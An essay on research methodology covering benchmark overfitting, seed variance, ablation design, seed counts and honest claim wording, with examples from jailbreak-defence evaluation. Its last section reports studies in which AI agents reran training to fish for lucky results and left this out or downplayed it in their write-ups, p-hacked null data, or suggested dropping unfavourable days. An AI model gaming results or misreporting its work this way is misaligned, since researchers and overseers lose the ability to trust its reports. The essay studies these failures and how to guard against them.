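Some research on mathematical reasoning has used much smaller tests. In early 2025, many papers reported that reinforcement learning, which here mostly means rewarding a model for correct final answers, had improved small language models. A common test was AIME'24, a set of 30 questions from an American school competition, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

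Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, first measured how stable these scores were by running each of nine models with 20 seeds. AIME'24 scores varied by up to 15 points, even though the seed here controls only how a finished model samples its answers. Moving one model between computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points.

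They then tested the published models on the same software, with settings tuned for each model and ten seeds per AIME test. They included AIME'25, the following year's questions. The table shows how many points each model gained over the model it started from.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Starting model | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
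| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| Open-RS2 | R1-Distill 1.5B | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5 7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the re-test, none of their three models was significantly better than the starting model, even on the old questions. The discrepancy is probably due to noise or differences in the original set-up, because benchmark overfitting can't explain gains that disappear on the same test.

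LIMR and Oat-Zero fit the overfitting explanation better, since they improved clearly on the old questions and hardly at all on the new ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe this as a troubling trend. But AIME'25 is also harder, and the starting model answered fewer than three of its 30 questions correctly. LIMR also gained 6 to 18 points on four other mathematics tests, so at least some of what it learned wasn't specific to AIME'24. Open Reasoner Zero, though, gained almost 16 points on AIME'25 from a starting score of zero, so a model of that size could learn to solve some of the new questions. Overfitting is plausible for LIMR and Oat-Zero, but 60 questions are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

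The evidence that FastCuRL overfitted is weak. The paper counts it as overfitted because its gain on the new questions wasn't significant, but its gains on the two tests differ by less than one question. Extra seeds reduce the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from having only 30 questions in each test.

DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero kept nearly all of their gains on the new questions. OpenThinker, which learned from worked solutions written by a larger model, beat its starting model by 18.2 points on the old questions and 18.7 on the new ones. These results apply to particular training recipes for small models and don't show how well reinforcement learning works in much larger ones.

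### What to expect from safety benchmarks

Most jailbreak benchmarks are much closer in size to AIME than to ImageNet, and they usually sort answers into only two classes, harmful and harmless. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) identifies a larger number of classes as an important protection against overfitting. A random guess is right half the time with two classes but only once in a thousand on ImageNet, so lucky guesses are much harder to accumulate there.

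Safety papers often report several scores, such as attack success, refusals of harmless requests and general ability. Responding only to new records then gives less protection, because a variant can set a record under one weighting of the scores and not under another. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows logarithmically, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

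Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined the rules that had scored well, much as in the voting trick. When the leaderboard showed only new records for the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. The figure rose to 95% when the leaderboard instead showed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. This was a deliberate attack, and they leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

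Safety researchers also often build a method with a known test in mind. Hardt's essay compares this to a student cramming for an exam, since a worse model can rank higher when its training data resembles the test. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing AI with human exams, adds that rankings are stable only when all the models learn from the same data. If a team writes its refusal examples after reading the benchmark, but its baseline uses older examples, the comparison does not meet that condition. Hardt suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test, which would make the comparison between a baseline and a defence fairer.

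A large gap between two defences on a reused benchmark will therefore probably persist on similar new prompts, especially if both teams had the same access to the test, but a gap of a few points may not. The safety gains in the earlier cases, however, collapsed mostly because other researchers changed the kind of test. The gradient-blocking image defences and TAR failed under different attacks or, for TAR, a different question format. New examples of the original test would have revealed little of this weakness.

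### Fresh prompts and different prompts

A method can overfit to the particular prompts in a test, or the test can measure the wrong thing. The second problem is a lack of construct validity, the subject of *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Suppose the invented jailbreak defence, which scored 12% on its 200 benchmark prompts, scores 18% on 200 new prompts written in the same way. Overfitting to the sample could explain that increase. If it scores 45% when attackers spread each request over several messages, the benchmark was too narrow. Testing on more single-message prompts, however many, wouldn't have revealed this or exposed a component that only fools the judge.

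A rise from 12% to 18% could also mean that the new prompts are harder. Running the baseline on them too would help check this, much as Recht and colleagues compared many models on both image tests. If the baseline also rises, from 31% to 37%, the defence still leads by 19 points and there is no sign of overfitting. If the baseline stays at 31%, the lead has shrunk to 13 points. With only 200 prompts in each set, though, the six-point rise has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

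## Experiments that remove one component

If the hypothetical jailbreak defence keeps its lead on fresh prompts, readers will want to know which components produced the lead. Researchers usually test this by removing one component at a time, but the result of each removal depends on which other components are in the system.

A simpler defence might have two components, A and B, and a score where higher is better. The columns give two possible sets of results.

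| Components in use | A and B overlap | A and B need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| A alone | 64 | 60 |
| B alone | 64 | 60 |
| Both | 65 | 65 |

If components A and B overlap, removing either one from the full defence might lower the score from 65 to 64, so each seems to be worth 1 point. Adding either one to the baseline would then raise the score from 60 to 64, so each seems to be worth 4 points. The estimates for A and B add up to 2 points when components are removed and 8 when they are added, but the two components together raise the score by 5.

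The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the gain among the components by averaging what each one adds over every possible order of adding them. A adds 4 points if it is added before B and 1 point if it is added after, so its value is 2.5. B's value is also 2.5, and the two values add up to the total gain of 5 points.

If A and B work only together, removing either one loses all 5 points and adding either one alone gains nothing. The Shapley values are still 2.5 each, but a developer who copies only A into a similar baseline would gain 4 points if the components overlap and nothing if they work only together.

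The interaction separates the two cases:

interaction = both − A alone − B alone + neither

The interaction is −3 when the components overlap and +5 when they depend on each other. It is calculated from four noisy scores. If the noise in each score is independent and has a standard deviation of 1 point, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, so an interaction of −3 from single runs would be weak evidence of overlap.

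Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found overlap between attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. The small model Xu tested had learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text, and its accuracy was 84.3% with every head working. Switching off four important heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points, a total of 36.6. Switching off all four together lowered it by 69.2 points.

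### Designs and their cost

A leave-one-out ablation compares the full method with versions that each lack one component. With k components, this takes k + 1 variants, as does adding each component separately to the baseline. Neither design measures interactions on its own, but running both takes only 2k + 2 variants, or 10 for four components. If the gain from adding a component to the baseline differs from the loss from removing it from the full method by more than the noise, that component interacts with the others.

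Many papers instead add the components one at a time and keep each one in place. The credit each component gets then depends on the order in which they were added. In the sample table from the writing exercise for AI agents, the first of the three modules seemed to matter most, which may be because it was the best or only because it was added first.

A full factorial design runs every combination of components, so k components require 2^k variants, or 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. Exact Shapley values require all of these variants too. With four components, the factorial is fairly efficient because every run helps to measure every component. Each component is present in eight of the 16 variants and absent from the other eight, so its average effect is the difference between two means of eight runs. A leave-one-out design would need eight runs of each of its five variants, 40 in total, to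 measure each effect as precisely. If the components interact, the two designs measure different effects, because the factorial averages over the presence and absence of the other components.

Krishnamachari suggests a fractional factorial, which runs a structured subset of the combinations, when the full grid would take too many runs. But this design can make a component appear to help when the gain comes from an interaction between other components. Suppose a team with components A, B and C runs only four variants, each component alone and all three together. A does nothing, but B and C add 5 points when used together, so each component alone scores 60 and all three together score 65. The two variants with A average 62.5 and the two without it average 60, so A appears to add 2.5 points. The team can trust this design only if it has reason to think that B and C don't interact.

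### Retuning after a removal

The best settings for a full method may work badly once a component is removed. In the invented defence, removing the extra loss term raised the attack success rate from 12% to 21%, but the learning rate had been chosen for the full defence. If a better learning rate would have brought the 21% down to 15%, the term accounts for only three points of the nine-point increase.

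Retuning all four variants would take 128 runs, whereas the developers ran four. Repeating their search of 40 settings for the three variants that keep the loss term would take 120 runs, and the variant without it would need eight, one for each learning rate. Their table still shows what happens in the narrower case where someone deletes a component from the published recipe and changes nothing else.

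Some researchers deliberately keep the settings fixed, as Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) did in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt dozens of published changes that had seemed to improve the transformer, the network design behind most language models. They tested these in one codebase, using a baseline with 223 million parameters, and found that most made no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small, added parameters or computation, or came from the same codebase.

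Coding errors probably don't explain this. The team wrote to the developers of 12 of the changes, and all six who replied confirmed that the new code was correct.

Poor settings may explain some of the weak results. The team tested this on one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With the shared settings, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the standard transformer. The best of 25 other configurations reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap. The configurations that helped also cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger, so the improvement didn't come purely from tuning.

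Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change shouldn't need special settings, and that the shared settings should have suited some of the changes by chance. This is a good argument for someone who wants an improvement that works immediately, but it is weaker evidence that a component is useless, because the shared settings came from T5, an earlier model close to the standard transformer.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes to the Transformer, again without tuning each one. Their baseline had 1.2 billion parameters and averaged 48.3% on 12 benchmarks. After correcting for multiple tests, they found significant gains from only two changes, Softpick (0.9 points) and HybridNorm (0.7 points). At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down on all three seeds, though the researchers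 acknowledge that different settings might have fixed this.

The evidence for HybridNorm was thin even at the smaller size. The researchers compared one HybridNorm run with three baseline runs and treated the standard deviation of those three as exact. A t-test that allows for so few runs gives a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. Softpick has better support, since all three of its runs beat all three baseline runs and it also beat the baseline at the larger size.

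In the same sweep, the benefits of QK-Norm and Selective Attention probably overlap. Both change how the model weighs earlier words. Separately, they gained 0.5 and 0.4 points, but together they gained only 0.2. Either one would therefore look helpful if added to the baseline, but harmful if judged by removing it from the combination. The interaction is −0.75 points, about twice its standard error. The overlap appeared again at 3 billion parameters, where the gains were 1.4 and 1.1 points separately and 1.2 together, but each of those figures comes from a single run.

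The choice of metric also matters. Replacing the function that turns attention scores into weights raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy by 16 points.

### Matched replacements

Removing a component often removes something else too. If the developers of the invented defence take out the jailbreak prompts, the model also trains on less data and for fewer steps, and either could make it less safe. If they instead replace the jailbreak prompts with the same number of plain harmful requests of similar length, the amount of data and computation stays the same, so any remaining difference in safety probably comes from the jailbreak wording. Similarly, a removed module needs a simple substitute with the same number of parameters. Krishnamachari considers such swaps the most rigorous kind of ablation when a natural substitute exists.

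Matching a modified model to the baseline in both parameter count and computation may be impossible. In the comparison by Narang and colleagues, the Switch Transformer needed about as much computation as the baseline but had 1.1 billion parameters, compared with the baseline's 223 million. The Universal Transformer had only 84 million parameters but needed 3.6 times as much computation as the baseline. Researchers have to choose which quantity to match and state their choice.

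A replacement can also do damage that looks like a benefit of the original component. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Correctness* with TabLLM, a language model that makes predictions from table rows written out as text. TabLLM's developers had compared the real column names with names shuffled between columns. On the Credit-g dataset, the real names gave an AUC 0.066 higher than the shuffled ones. But neutral placeholder names scored 0.003 higher than the real ones, so the real names had not helped and the gap arose because the shuffled names misled the model.

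On another dataset, the real names beat the placeholders by 0.089, but a comparison with the shuffled names hid this benefit because the shuffled names beat the real ones by 0.032.

Sheem and colleagues tried 24 ways of assigning neutral placeholders and found that the estimated effect of real names depended on the assignment. On four of the nine datasets, the estimate was positive with some assignments and negative with others, though the evidence for a true reversal was clear on only one. A component that supplies knowledge also helps less when the model can get that knowledge elsewhere. The average benefit of real names across the datasets fell from 0.088 to 0.007 once the model had 512 labelled examples to learn from.

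### An audit of 25 published comparisons

In September 2026, Sheem and colleagues also published an audit of 25 comparisons from nine earlier studies. Each comparison altered or removed something meaningful in the input, such as column names or descriptions. To support a claim that this meaning improves prediction, a control had to meet three requirements:

- It removes the meaning under test.
- It preserves all the other information and the way the model receives it.
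- It leaves the model and the training procedure unchanged.

The studies contain 18 explicit claims of this kind. One had a control that met all three requirements, and 11 had controls that failed at least one. The published descriptions of the other six were too incomplete to judge their controls. In one failed control, the prompt without column names also left out the task description.

All nine studies are about prediction from tables, and Sheem and colleagues chose them mainly from papers they had read for their own project. They warn that the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. A failed control also doesn't show that a claim is false, because the column names may still have helped.

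The judgments were difficult, and the two coders at first agreed on the second requirement for only 15 of the 25 comparisons. They then divided it into more specific checks and coded everything again. Their new answers led to the same verdict on 15 of the 18 claims before they discussed the other three, so other coders might reach slightly different totals.

### A random control that depended on the seed

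When interpretability researchers switch off part of a trained network, they often compare the result with switching off a random part of the same size. Xu used such a control in Pythia 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The model had to continue a repeated pattern by predicting B when a text contained A followed by B and then A again. It did this correctly in 4.05% of 2,000 artificial sequences. Xu identified 11 attention heads that seemed responsible, and switching them off reduced accuracy to zero.

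Switching off any 11 heads in those layers might have had the same effect. To check, Xu switched off randomly chosen heads instead, taking the same number from each layer. With the published seed, accuracy rose to 36.05%.

A reader who saw only that draw could conclude that the random set included heads that suppress the ability, and that removing them makes the model nine times as accurate. Xu looked for such heads in three follow-up tests and found no consistent explanation. Eight more seeds averaged 8.02%, with results from 0.65% to 28.30%. Sampling error with 2,000 sequences is far too small to explain that range, so the result depended heavily on which heads the seed selected.

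Switching off the most damaging random set cut accuracy from 4.05% to 0.65%, almost as much as switching off the 11 identified heads. On its own, this result would have misleadingly suggested that the identified heads mattered no more than random ones. Switching them off did more damage than switching off any of the nine random sets, but even if they were no different from random heads, removing them would do the most damage of the ten sets one time in ten. Xu's stronger evidence comes from similar experiments on other models.

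Xu recommends at least five seeds when a random control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the result stays near the baseline. That rule could miss a problem like this one, because a first draw near 4% could have come from the same wide spread, and the rule would not have required more seeds.

### How well language models plan ablations

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can choose good ablations. In a 2026 revision of AblationBench, Abramovich and Chechik gave models two tasks. The first was to propose ablations after reading a paper only up to its method section, and the second was to find the missing ablations that reviewers had requested. The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the reference ablations, averaged over the two tasks, and about a third of its proposals matched a reference ablation.

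Ten PhD students also tried the first task, each on one paper. Their F1 score was 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The students chose their papers from a list of 15, so they may have picked topics they knew.

Models were better at suggesting which component to remove than what to replace it with. They often proposed a different hyperparameter value instead of a meaningful substitute for the component. This is a serious weakness because many ablations need a matched replacement to be valid.

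The benchmark gives credit for a proposal that targets the same part of the method as a reference ablation and changes it in a similar way, so a plan can score well even if it includes no retuning or extra seeds. The benchmark seems to penalise few good new ideas, though. Of 105 proposals by GPT-5.4 that Abramovich and Chechik checked, 58 matched the paper's own ablations and only 7 others were valuable.

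In *ABGEN*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models an easier starting point by telling them which component to test and asking them to design the experiment. The 1,500 examples came from 807 papers on language processing. Human reviewers rated experts' designs 4.80 out of 5 on average, and those of the best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, 4.11. The gap was largest on faithfulness, where the model scored 4.00 and the experts 4.93. The model's designs were more likely to contradict the set-up of the main experiment, which can make an ablation unfair.

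An automated judge missed the difference, scoring DeepSeek's designs 4.85 for faithfulness and the experts' 4.84. A team that lets one model plan its ablations and another approve them could therefore overlook the kinds of flaws that human reviewers noticed. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

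## Standards for a credible claim about a component

The errors in the earlier cases have known remedies, but a team has to apply them in the right order. Fresh seeds are little use if the team picks its winner after seeing their results, and a held-out test doesn't correct for an untuned baseline. The steps below are for a team that wants to claim that a component improves a method. In these steps, an arm is one of the conditions being compared, such as the baseline alone or the baseline with one component added.

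1. State the claim and the primary comparison. Before training anything, the team writes down which two arms it will compare, on which metric, and how large a difference would matter. This stops it from choosing the most flattering of many possible analyses afterwards. The note should also say when the team will drop a failed run. Krishnamachari advises against dropping runs because of their scores, and adds that a method's crash rate can be a result in itself. This step takes an afternoon and no computing.
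2. Screen the variants. The team tries many ideas cheaply and treats good scores only as leads. If the screen is separate from the final test, the lucky errors that put a variant on top don't enter the final estimate. The drawback is that a short screen will miss some components that work.
3. Freeze the short list. The team names its finalists and adds no more, which fixes the number of tests it has to correct for. This is free, but an idea that arrives late has to wait for the next study.
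4. Retune every arm, baseline included, with the same budget. Otherwise a method can win because its developers searched harder. The paper should say what kind of budget it equalised, since equal trials and equal computing time can favour different methods. The cost grows with every arm, including the ablated ones.
5. Rerun every arm with fresh seeds at its chosen settings. This removes the luck that helped those settings win, and it shows how much scores vary between seeds. It is often the most expensive step.
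6. Test once on held-out data. A defence should also face attacks that played no part in its development, because it may stop only the attacks its developers trained against. This step needs no more training, but the team has to attack every seed's model, which can cost more than training if the attack is slow. It also uses up the test, so the next project will need new prompts.
7. Publish every run, including the screening runs and the crashes, with its settings, seed and score. Readers can then count the comparisons and redo the analysis. This costs some storage and possibly some embarrassment.

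### How many seeds each arm needs

Suppose that scores in both arms vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and that the arms' true averages differ by δ. With n seeds per arm, the difference between the measured averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). As in the calculation for prompts, an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level requires a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

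n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ²/δ²

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 seeds per arm, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02, which increases the requirement for a one-standard-deviation difference from 16 seeds per arm to about 30.

| True difference | One test | Corrected for 4 tests | Corrected for 20 tests |
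|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16 | 23 | 30 |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 63 | 90 | 120 |
| 1/3 standard deviation | 142 | 201 | 269 |

These numbers apply only if the team already knows σ. A t-test, which estimates σ from the same runs, needs one to three more seeds per arm.

In the invented jailbreak defence, removing the learning-rate schedule raised the attack success rate from 12% to 13%. If the rate has a standard deviation of three percentage points across seeds, confirming a one-point effect would take about 140 seeds per arm. Most teams would do better to say they don't know whether the schedule helps.

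A team needs a rough value for σ to plan how many seeds to run, and Krishnamachari suggests estimating it from a pilot of about ten seeds. That estimate is loose. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one, so a team that plans for 16 seeds might need anything from 8 to 53.

Running both arms on the same seeds can reduce the number of seeds needed, but only if seeds that give good results in one arm tend to do so in the other. If the correlation between paired runs is 0.5, a comparison that would have needed 16 seeds needs 8. A new loss term may change training so much that little correlation remains, and the pilot can show whether this happens.

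Each trained model counts as one observation, however many prompts it answers. If 30 models each answer 200 prompts, the team has 6,000 answers but only 30 independent training runs. Treating the answers as independent is an error called pseudoreplication, and Krishnamachari warns that it can make intervals more than ten times too narrow. The simple fix is to reduce each run to one score and compare those scores. More seeds don't make up for having few prompts, so the number of prompts needs a separate calculation.

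A claim that a component makes no difference needs its own test, because a non-significant result may only mean there were too few runs. Krishnamachari recommends choosing a margin in advance and checking that the whole 95% interval for the difference lies inside it. With 30 seeds per arm, that interval extends about half a standard deviation on either side of the estimate. Half a standard deviation is 1.5 points in the invented defence, so the team could support a claim of "within two points" only if the measured difference was half a point or less.

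### Two ways to spend 400 runs

Suppose a team can do 400 training runs and has 39 candidate components. It compares the baseline with 39 arms, each the baseline plus one component.

| | Weak plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 40 arms × 10 settings = 400 runs | 40 arms × 5 settings = 200 runs |
| Retuning | None | 5 arms × 10 trials = 50 runs |
| Fresh seeds | None | 5 arms × 30 seeds = 150 runs |
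| Average lead of the top arm if no component works | 1.4 standard deviations | 0.2 standard deviations |

The weak plan favours the components even though every arm gets ten trials, because the team will compare the best component, picked from 390 trials, with a baseline that had only ten. If no component does anything, the best one will still beat the baseline 39 times out of 40, assuming that all the settings are equally good and the errors are independent. Its lead will average 1.4 standard deviations, or about four points in the invented defence.

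With one seed per setting, the team also can't tell a good setting from a lucky seed. The winning score shows only that the best of 400 runs used that component. Averaging each arm's ten runs would still reveal a very large effect, and the scores are a reasonable guide to what to test next.

In the better plan, the five final arms are the baseline and the four components that did best in the screen. The team retunes all five and runs each with 30 fresh seeds. After correcting for four tests, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. If it tests on held-out prompts, it can claim that adding a particular component to this baseline improved the score by a stated amount.

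The team can't claim that the other 35 components don't work. Under the same assumptions, a component with an effect of one standard deviation has only about a 54% chance of reaching the short list and then about a 90% chance of passing the final test, so the plan finds it about half the time. A component with an effect of two standard deviations reaches the short list 96% of the time. The team also can't rank the finalists without comparing them with each other. Nor can it assume that a component would add as much to a method that already has several others.

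Running 30 seeds does not remove the luck involved in tuning. The team tunes each arm only once, so if the search happens to pick a poor setting, all 30 runs are handicapped. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. It compared the ideal procedure, which repeats the whole search before every run, with one that uses less compute by tuning once and repeating only the training.

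When only the initial weights changed between the faster runs, the average of 100 runs was at best as precise as that of two ideal runs. When the data split, data order and other random choices changed too, it was as precise as the average of 2 to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. The 100 faster runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal procedure. In the better plan, the team should therefore vary everything it can between the 30 runs. This keeps the runs from all sharing the same chance error, even though changing more things might seem to add noise.

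### Wording that fits the evidence

Many teams can't complete all seven steps, but they can still publish useful results if their claims match the steps they did. The table gives wording for claims about a component called A, ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Each of the last two rows adds to the evidence in the row above.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Highest score in a sweep | "The best run observed, out of 400, used A." |
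| One of the best arms in a screen with equal tuning | "A is a promising lead." |
| Equal retuning and fresh seeds, on a benchmark used in development | "Adding A improved the score on this benchmark by 3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5)." |
| Held-out prompts, and attacks not used in development | "Adding A also helped on new prompts and against these two new attacks." |
| A matched replacement for A, retuned and run on the same number of seeds | "A causes the gain in these settings." |

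A claim about "these settings" should name the model, the baseline and the attacks. The matched replacement in the last row rules out extra data or computation as the cause. To claim that A causes part of a larger method's gain, the team also has to remove A from that method, because components can overlap or depend on each other. For a claim that a safeguard withstands attackers, the worst run matters more than the average.

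By this scale, the printed table for the invented defence supports only the first row, which here is the claim that the best of 40 settings had an attack success rate of 12%. Supporting the claim that "every component contributes" would require equal tuning, more seeds and fresh prompts for all four ablated variants.

A reviewer can check most of this with a few questions:

- Which comparison was the main one, and did the authors choose it before seeing the results?
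- How many runs did they do in total, including those missing from the tables?
- Did the baseline and the ablated variants get the same tuning budget as the full method?
- How many fresh training seeds does each row have, and what changed between runs?
- Is there an interval for the difference between the arms, as well as for each arm's score?
- Did the final prompts or attacks influence any earlier choice?
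- Does the replacement match the component in data, parameters and computation?
- Can readers get the result of every run, including failed ones?

### How existing rules compare

Conference checklists cover only part of what a credible claim needs. The 2021 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included a question on whether authors report error bars. An author who trained one model per arm and never tuned the baseline could truthfully answer yes by reporting error bars that reflect only variation from the choice of test prompts.

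Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation in training as possible and using several data splits, because the choice of data caused the most variation in their tests. The initial weights, which researchers vary most often, generally caused less than half as much, and hyperparameter search caused about as much as the initial weights.

They also propose judging a method by how often it would beat its rival in a single pair of runs. The confidence interval for that probability has to lie entirely above 50% and reach 75%. If scores follow a bell curve, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a difference of 0.95 standard deviations, so their threshold for a meaningful gain is close to the one-standard-deviation difference that needs 16 seeds.

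Simulations compared this rule with the usual rules, which accepted a method if it led by about two standard deviations, the typical size of a published improvement.

| Rule | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in one run of each method | About 10% | About 75% |
| Lead in the average of 50 runs | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Chance of winning, estimated from 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

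The second row shows how a team can waste extra runs. Averaging 50 runs gives a precise estimate, but a team that still requires a lead of two standard deviations will reject most real improvements.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) for researchers who can do only 3 to 10 runs per task. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games. The usual summary, the median score across games, became stable only after 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of scores and averages the rest, gave much narrower confidence intervals from the same runs.

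Agarwal and colleagues also found that the algorithm CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, because the two were scored differently. CURL's developers had reported a maximum over several evaluations instead of the final performance. When they scored DER the same way, Agarwal and colleagues found that it did far better than CURL's published result.

Agarwal and colleagues' method gains precision by pooling runs from many tasks. A jailbreak defence tested on one or two benchmarks has much less to pool, so it needs more runs per task. Agarwal and colleagues also advise against significance tests, because a yes-or-no result doesn't show the size of the effect. That is a good reason to report intervals and, as they did, publish every run. A team still needs a threshold for planning how many seeds to run, and 80% power at the 5% level is convenient.

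Miller's 2024 guide to error bars covers the uncertainty from using a limited set of questions and from sampling a finished model's answers. Its methods for paired questions and repeated answers fit well into the sixth step, but they can't measure how much results vary between training seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small mathematics tests, but these runs can't measure that variation either, because their seeds control how a model samples its answers, not how it is trained.

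Among the newer rules, Krishnamachari's 2026 tutorial has the broadest list, with ten minimum requirements. They include a falsifiable hypothesis, strong baselines, several seeds, intervals and a report of where the method doesn't help. The tutorial treats 10 seeds as a practical minimum and 30 as comfortable, which agrees with the calculation for effects of about one standard deviation. None of the ten items specifically requires equal tuning budgets, although unequal budgets were the main fault in several of the optimizer comparisons.

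### Large models and small laboratories

One objection is that nobody can train a very large model 30 times. But with one run per arm, the formula gives a detectable difference of about four standard deviations, and few components have effects that large. Even this figure assumes that the team already knows σ from another source.

The team can still follow the whole procedure on smaller models and then run each arm once at full size. It could report that A helped at three smaller sizes and that the full-size comparison was consistent with this. It shouldn't claim that the gain will be as large in bigger models, because the optimizers' advantages shrank as models grew. Many safety methods fine-tune an existing model, which costs far less than pretraining, so the objection is weaker for them.

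The other common worry is that strict rules would favour rich laboratories. A fixed minimum of 30 seeds probably would, because the amount of computing needed differs so much between fields. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 GPU-days. Matching the wording of a claim to the strength of its evidence is fairer, because a small group can publish a promising lead and leave the confirmation to someone else.

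A small group can also test fewer components. With 100 runs, it could test one component against the baseline, giving each arm 10 tuning trials and 40 fresh seeds. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 standard deviations, and its claim would be much stronger than any claim from the weak plan's 400 runs.

Loose rules also often create extra work for other researchers. Beyer and colleagues point out that when each paper uses its own small selection of prompts, later teams have to retrain and rerun all the baselines to make a fair comparison. Across the field, this takes more computing time than the first team saves. Publishing every run would help small groups most, because they could reuse a baseline that someone else had tuned, provided the set-up was identical.

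### When AI agents run the sweep

AI agents can now propose variants, train them and write the paper. Researchers' time used to limit how many comparisons anyone tried, but when agents do the work, extra comparisons take almost none of it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes this argument about studies in which agents are the participants, and recommends fixing the analysis in advance. The argument is just as strong when agents do the research.

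The most direct evidence comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study from the research institute Epoch AI. Two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. When they made little progress, both reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

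This result comes from one task and two models, but it matches the large alignment study with 1,601 methods, where agents resubmitted unchanged models to gain from noise. A reader of either agent's paper could not have corrected for the selection.

Agents also select results when they analyse existing data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a valid test chosen in advance would do so 5% of the time. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, but the corrections didn't solve the problem because the agents had chosen which comparisons to count after seeing the data.

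Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that would be impractical with a human analyst. They reset the agent and rerun it on many subsamples of the data, recording how often it picks the analysis it originally chose. Suppose the agent picks that analysis 2.4 times as often when the p-value is as low as the original, compared with its overall rate. The corrected p-value is then roughly 2.4 times the original, so 0.03 becomes 0.07. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. Applying it to a training sweep would take a lot of compute, because each replay would have to include new training runs.

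People can also push agents towards selective results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. In some sessions, the agent suggested ways to make a result significant, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. The operators now audit finished sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, data excluded after the fact, and experiments that someone extended after seeing the results.

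Selective reporting isn't inevitable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which reviewers read all the agents' code and raw calls to the language models, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 people had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick. The task and instructions may matter a great deal. Asking for a compelling finding or the highest score seems especially likely to encourage selective reporting.

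Even an agent that hides nothing can put the wrong number in a table. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied 135 papers that nine agents had written for a research benchmark. Only 21 of them had passed the benchmark's integrity check. The study traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the 135 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Simply searching those files for the number would have missed 87% to 95% of these errors.

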